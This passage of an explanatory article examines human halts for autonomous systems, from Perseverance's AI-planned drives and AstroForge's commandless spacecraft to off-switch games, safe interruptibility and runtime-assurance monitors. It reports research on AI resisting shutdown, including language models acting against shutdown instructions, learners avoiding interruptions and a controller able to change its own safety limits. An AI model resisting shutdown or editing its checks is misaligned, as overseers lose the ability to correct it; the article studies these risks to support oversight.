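3. Engineers ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables.
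4. They sent the commands to Mars.

The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The second drive took two and a half hours, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), which works out at about 2.7 centimetres per second. NASA's map of that drive shows that the rover stayed close to the planned route.

This arrangement makes a human halt easier. The waypoints were fixed before they were sent from Earth, so engineers could read them first, and the rover would not have followed them without the engineers' consent. Once the rover was driving, the signal delay ruled out a timely stop from Earth, as on any other drive. The rover's own software considered different paths as it went.

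The digital twin is a limited check. NASA says it used the twin to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software, which is a narrower test than whether the route was wise. If a simulator uses the same orbital map as the model, it can't reveal a rock that is missing from the map. NASA's announcement also doesn't say how often engineers had to correct the model's waypoints, which would be better evidence of the model's reliability than two successful drives.

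### A spacecraft meant to receive no commands

AstroForge, an American company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to operate a spacecraft without approval from the ground. *'Without a single command from the ground'* (Wall, 2026) reports the company's statement that its Autonomy-1 spacecraft, planned for 2027, will complete its mission after separating from the rocket without receiving any commands from Earth. The spacecraft will send telemetry to Earth but receive nothing. An AI system called Solo will make the decisions, running on top of conventional flight software that always responds to the same input in the same way.

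The company presents the flight as a first for space exploration. It also has practical reasons to depend less on the ground, as its Odin mission showed in 2025. According to AstroForge's account, *Odin't*, trouble with a ground station left the team scrambling for alternatives during the most valuable period of contact. The first signal came seven hours into the mission, through an amateur radio operator in Germany with a 22-metre dish. Eight hours later, the team was still trying to send commands while fixing problems at its ground stations. AstroForge eventually lost the spacecraft. A spacecraft that needed no commands could have continued despite the trouble on the ground, unless it had a serious fault itself. It would also need less antenna time and fewer controllers, which matters to a company planning many missions.

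The main risk is that people could watch a mistake develop without being able to correct it. Controllers saved Starliner on its first flight by sending new commands, but nobody could do that for AstroForge's Autonomy-1. It has no crew and is going away from Earth, so the most likely loss is the spacecraft itself, and AstroForge may reasonably accept that risk. The company could reduce it by fitting a receiver that accepts only a command to enter safe mode. If nobody had to send that command, the flight would still demonstrate a mission without commands.

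A government is also responsible for the flight. Eurasia Review notes that the Outer Space Treaty requires states to authorise private space activities and supervise them continually, but not to keep constant control from Earth. The article suggests that spacecraft record the rule, sensor data and software version behind each autonomous decision. Autonomy-1 could send such a record, which would help investigators afterwards but couldn't be used to stop anything.

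| | Perseverance's AI-planned drives | Autonomy-1, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI decides | Waypoints for one drive | Actions for the whole mission after separation |
| Human check | Engineers verify the commands before each drive | Testing before launch |
| If people do nothing | The rover does not start the drive | The mission continues |
| Stopping an action under way | Software on the rover | Software on the spacecraft |
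| Status in mid-November 2026 | Two drives completed | Not launched |

### A trial in shadow mode

AstroForge intends to run Solo first in *shadow mode* on another spacecraft, DeepSpace-2, which will record Solo's decisions without carrying them out. Engineers can then compare those decisions with what the spacecraft actually did, at little risk to the mission.

A good result would still leave a lot of uncertainty because, as with tests of flight termination systems, ruling out even a modest failure rate takes a long run of successes. If Solo made 300 independent decisions without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or an average of ten serious errors in a mission with 1,000 such decisions.

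Shadow mode also hides errors that build on each other. Suppose Solo would turn the spacecraft one degree too far. If Solo were in control, its next decision would start from the wrong orientation, and the error could grow. In the trial, the conventional software keeps the spacecraft pointed correctly, so the error does not carry over.

The trial may not happen in time to help. AstroForge lists DeepSpace-2 for the fourth quarter of 2026, but it is due to travel with IM-3, a lunar lander mission by Intuitive Machines. Asianet Newsable's *LUNR CEO Highlights ‘Record’ Q3* mentions IM-3 alongside a lunar satellite planned for launch in March or April 2027. According to Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026), the next four commercial Moon landers after Griffin-1, which is due in late 2026, are planned for 2027. These reports suggest that the trial has been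 delayed until spring 2027, though AstroForge doesn't appear to have announced a delay.

Autonomy-1 is to fly on the first launch of Stoke Space's Nova rocket. *Stoke Space raises $1 billion for fully reusable rockets* (Dinner, 2026) gives early 2027 as the target for that launch. First launches of new rockets are often late, but if this one is on time, AstroForge may have to either launch Autonomy-1 without the results of the trial or give up its place on the rocket.

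### The off-switch game

AstroForge's engineers chose to do without a human halt. Researchers have also asked whether a machine that weighs its own options would leave people able to halt it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled this in *The Off-Switch Game*, in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and defer to a person, who either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to benefit the person but is uncertain how good or bad the action would be for them.

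Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

A flawless person would allow the action when it was good and stop it when it was bad, so deferring is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The robot does better by leaving the switch in the person's hands. This holds for any set of values. If *U* is the value of the action and E means the average over everything the robot considers possible, then

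E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring to a flawless person, and the right side is the best the robot can do by itself. The two are equal if the robot is certain about the value of the action, because the person's decision then gives it no new information.

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice 30% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

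0.9 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.3 × (−20) = 6.3 − 0.6 = 5.7

This value is less than 7, so a robot that only maximises it would act at once and do better without an off switch. Compared with a flawless person, this one loses 2.7 by stopping good actions and 0.6 by allowing bad ones.

| Person's error rate | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once | Option with the higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 7 | Defer |
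| 10% | 7.9 | 7 | Defer |
| 18.2% (2 in 11) | 7 | 7 | Equal |
| 30% | 5.7 | 7 | Act at once |

Whether the robot should defer depends as much on its own confidence as on the person's skill. If it estimates a 30% chance of a bad outcome, acting has an expected value of only 1, while deferring to the same fallible person has an expected value of 3.1. If it estimates a 1% chance, it should defer only to someone who errs less than 2% of the time.

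The result therefore depends on the robot's confidence being justified. Suppose it believes the chance of harm is 10% when the true figure is 40%. It acts at once, expecting to gain 7, but the action is worth −2 on average. Deferring to the person who errs 30% of the time would have been worth 1.8. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) raises this objection and shows that a robot with a mistaken model of what people want can lose its reason to obey a shutdown command. A halt is most valuable when the machine's calculations are wrong, so it shouldn't depend on them.

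*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) questions another assumption, that the person knows everything the machine knows. It shows that a machine with private information may do best by avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational. For example, a controller might have a sensor reading that the operator can't see. Showing her the reading would usually be better than removing her switch, although the paper also shows that a limited channel for such messages can make the machine defer to the operator less often.

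These games describe idealised machines and don't predict how any particular model will behave. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports tests in which some language models acted against shutdown instructions.

### Learning that ignores interruptions

A machine may also learn to avoid halts just from experience. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that lead to higher totals. If people often interrupt the program in one place, it may learn to avoid that place.

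*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or do the more important job of fetching boxes from outside. If the robot is outside when it rains, a person stops it and brings it in. The designers want it to keep fetching boxes on dry days, but the interruptions reduce the reward it gets outside.

Here is a simplified version with numbers. Sorting is worth 6 and fetching a box is worth 10, but it rains half the time, and an interrupted trip is worth 0. Two common learning methods then reach different conclusions:

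- *Sarsa* learns from the action that actually came next, including one that a person forced on the robot. It values going outside at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. This is less than 6, so the robot learns to stay indoors.
- *Q-learning* learns from the best action available next, whatever the robot actually did. It values going outside at 10, so the robot continues to go out.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is *safely interruptible*, meaning that in the long run it learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. Sarsa lacks this property, but they described a modified version that has it. They also showed that an idealised learner for much more complex environments can be safely interruptible.

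The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of possible situations, each containing everything relevant to what happens next. It also assumes that the robot keeps trying every action in every situation, so people may interrupt it more and more often, but not so often that it stops exploring. A spacecraft can't meet these conditions in flight, since it can't try every thruster command thousands of times. The proof also covers only what the robot eventually learns, so it doesn't guarantee that a halt will work on a given day.

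El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) showed in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that when several machines learn together, one may change its behaviour because people interrupt another. If the machines can detect interruptions, one remedy is to leave the affected experiences out of the data they learn from.

Many systems stop learning before deployment, so a halt can't change how the model behaves afterwards. But engineers may train the next version on records from the previous one. If those records score every halt as a failure to finish the job, the new version may learn to avoid halts. Engineers should therefore mark human interruptions in the records and exclude them from the score.

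### Rules for infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to stop AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". That person must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

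The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems doesn't mention spacecraft, but it includes AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The law's introduction lists systems that monitor water pressure as an example. An AI system that only forecasts demand for a water company might not be covered, while one that prevents a water main from bursting probably would be.

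An amending law postponed these duties for critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so some plants may run older AI that does not meet Article 14.

The article sets no maximum time for a stop to take effect. It also doesn't require the stop to be independent of the AI, so a button that only sends a request to the AI's own software might appear to comply. The safe-state requirement is more useful, because a provider has to work out what the plant will do without the AI. Stopping a controller that regulates a city's water pressure could cause harm unless a conventional controller or a person takes over.

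The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published the voluntary guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. It covers AI in the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The guidance advises operators to keep people involved in important decisions and to build in failsafes so that the AI can fail without disrupting critical operations. It also warns against letting large language models make safety decisions and against losing the manual skills that staff need when the AI is unavailable.

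The guidance recommends sending plant data out to an AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back into the control network. The system could then recommend opening a valve, but a person or a conventional controller would have to send the command. This resembles the Perseverance drives, in which the model's output couldn't reach the rover until engineers had checked it.

### Keeping the stop outside the learned part

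If an AI system has to control equipment directly, engineers can put a simpler system between the two, an approach called *runtime assurance*. The learned controller proposes each command, a monitor checks whether the equipment is still within safe limits, and a conventional backup takes over if it isn't.

Suppose a learned controller runs a pump, and the pressure in the pipe must stay below 10 bar. In the worst case, the pressure rises by 0.5 bar per second and the backup needs 4 seconds to stop the rise, so the pressure can increase by 2 bar after the backup takes over. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the pressure may rise by another 0.05 bar before the next check. Setting the monitor to switch to the backup at 7.9 bar therefore keeps the worst-case peak at 9.95 bar.

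```
repeat every 0.1 seconds:
    pressure = reading from the monitor's own sensor
    if a person has pressed stop
       or pressure >= 7.9 bar
       or the reading is missing:
        stopped = true         # until a person resets it
    if stopped:
        run the backup: stop the pump, then shut the valve
    else:
        pass on the learned controller's command
```

The human halt and the automatic limit use the same route to the pump, and neither needs the learned controller to respond. Engineers can test these few lines thoroughly without understanding the model's internal numbers, and can leave them unchanged when training a new version. As with the factory stop, a separate circuit should be able to cut the pump's power if the computer running the monitor freezes. The stop record should also survive a restart.

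The controller loses some performance because it can never use the range between 7.9 and 10 bar. The monitor protects only against what it measures, so if the learned controller can overheat the pump at normal pressure, the monitor needs a temperature limit as well.

Engineers have begun to try this arrangement in space. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) reported in July that a neural network had controlled the orientation of a small satellite within a single orbit and without human intervention. The flight also tested a "watchdog", which detects unfamiliar situations so that a backup can take over, and "guardrails", which intervene when the satellite nears a set limit. Both ran in shadow mode while the network had control, whereas in AstroForge's trial the AI will be in shadow mode. AFRL learned how its safety systems would have responded, but the flight didn't test whether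 they could take control from the network.

*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) proposes a similar division for deep-space missions. A small AI model translates plain-language instructions into a formal planning language, while a separate "runtime shield" guards the system's behaviour. Shojaei argues that learned software is capable but hard to verify, whereas rule-based software is easier to certify but copes badly with unexpected situations. The division lets engineers concentrate the strictest proof on the shield.

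This separation can fail if the AI can change the shield's settings. A learned controller that can write to the plant's configuration files might change the 7.9 bar limit by mistake, or clear the record of a human stop during a routine restart. Its software account should therefore have no permission to change the limit, the monitor's sensor or the stop record.
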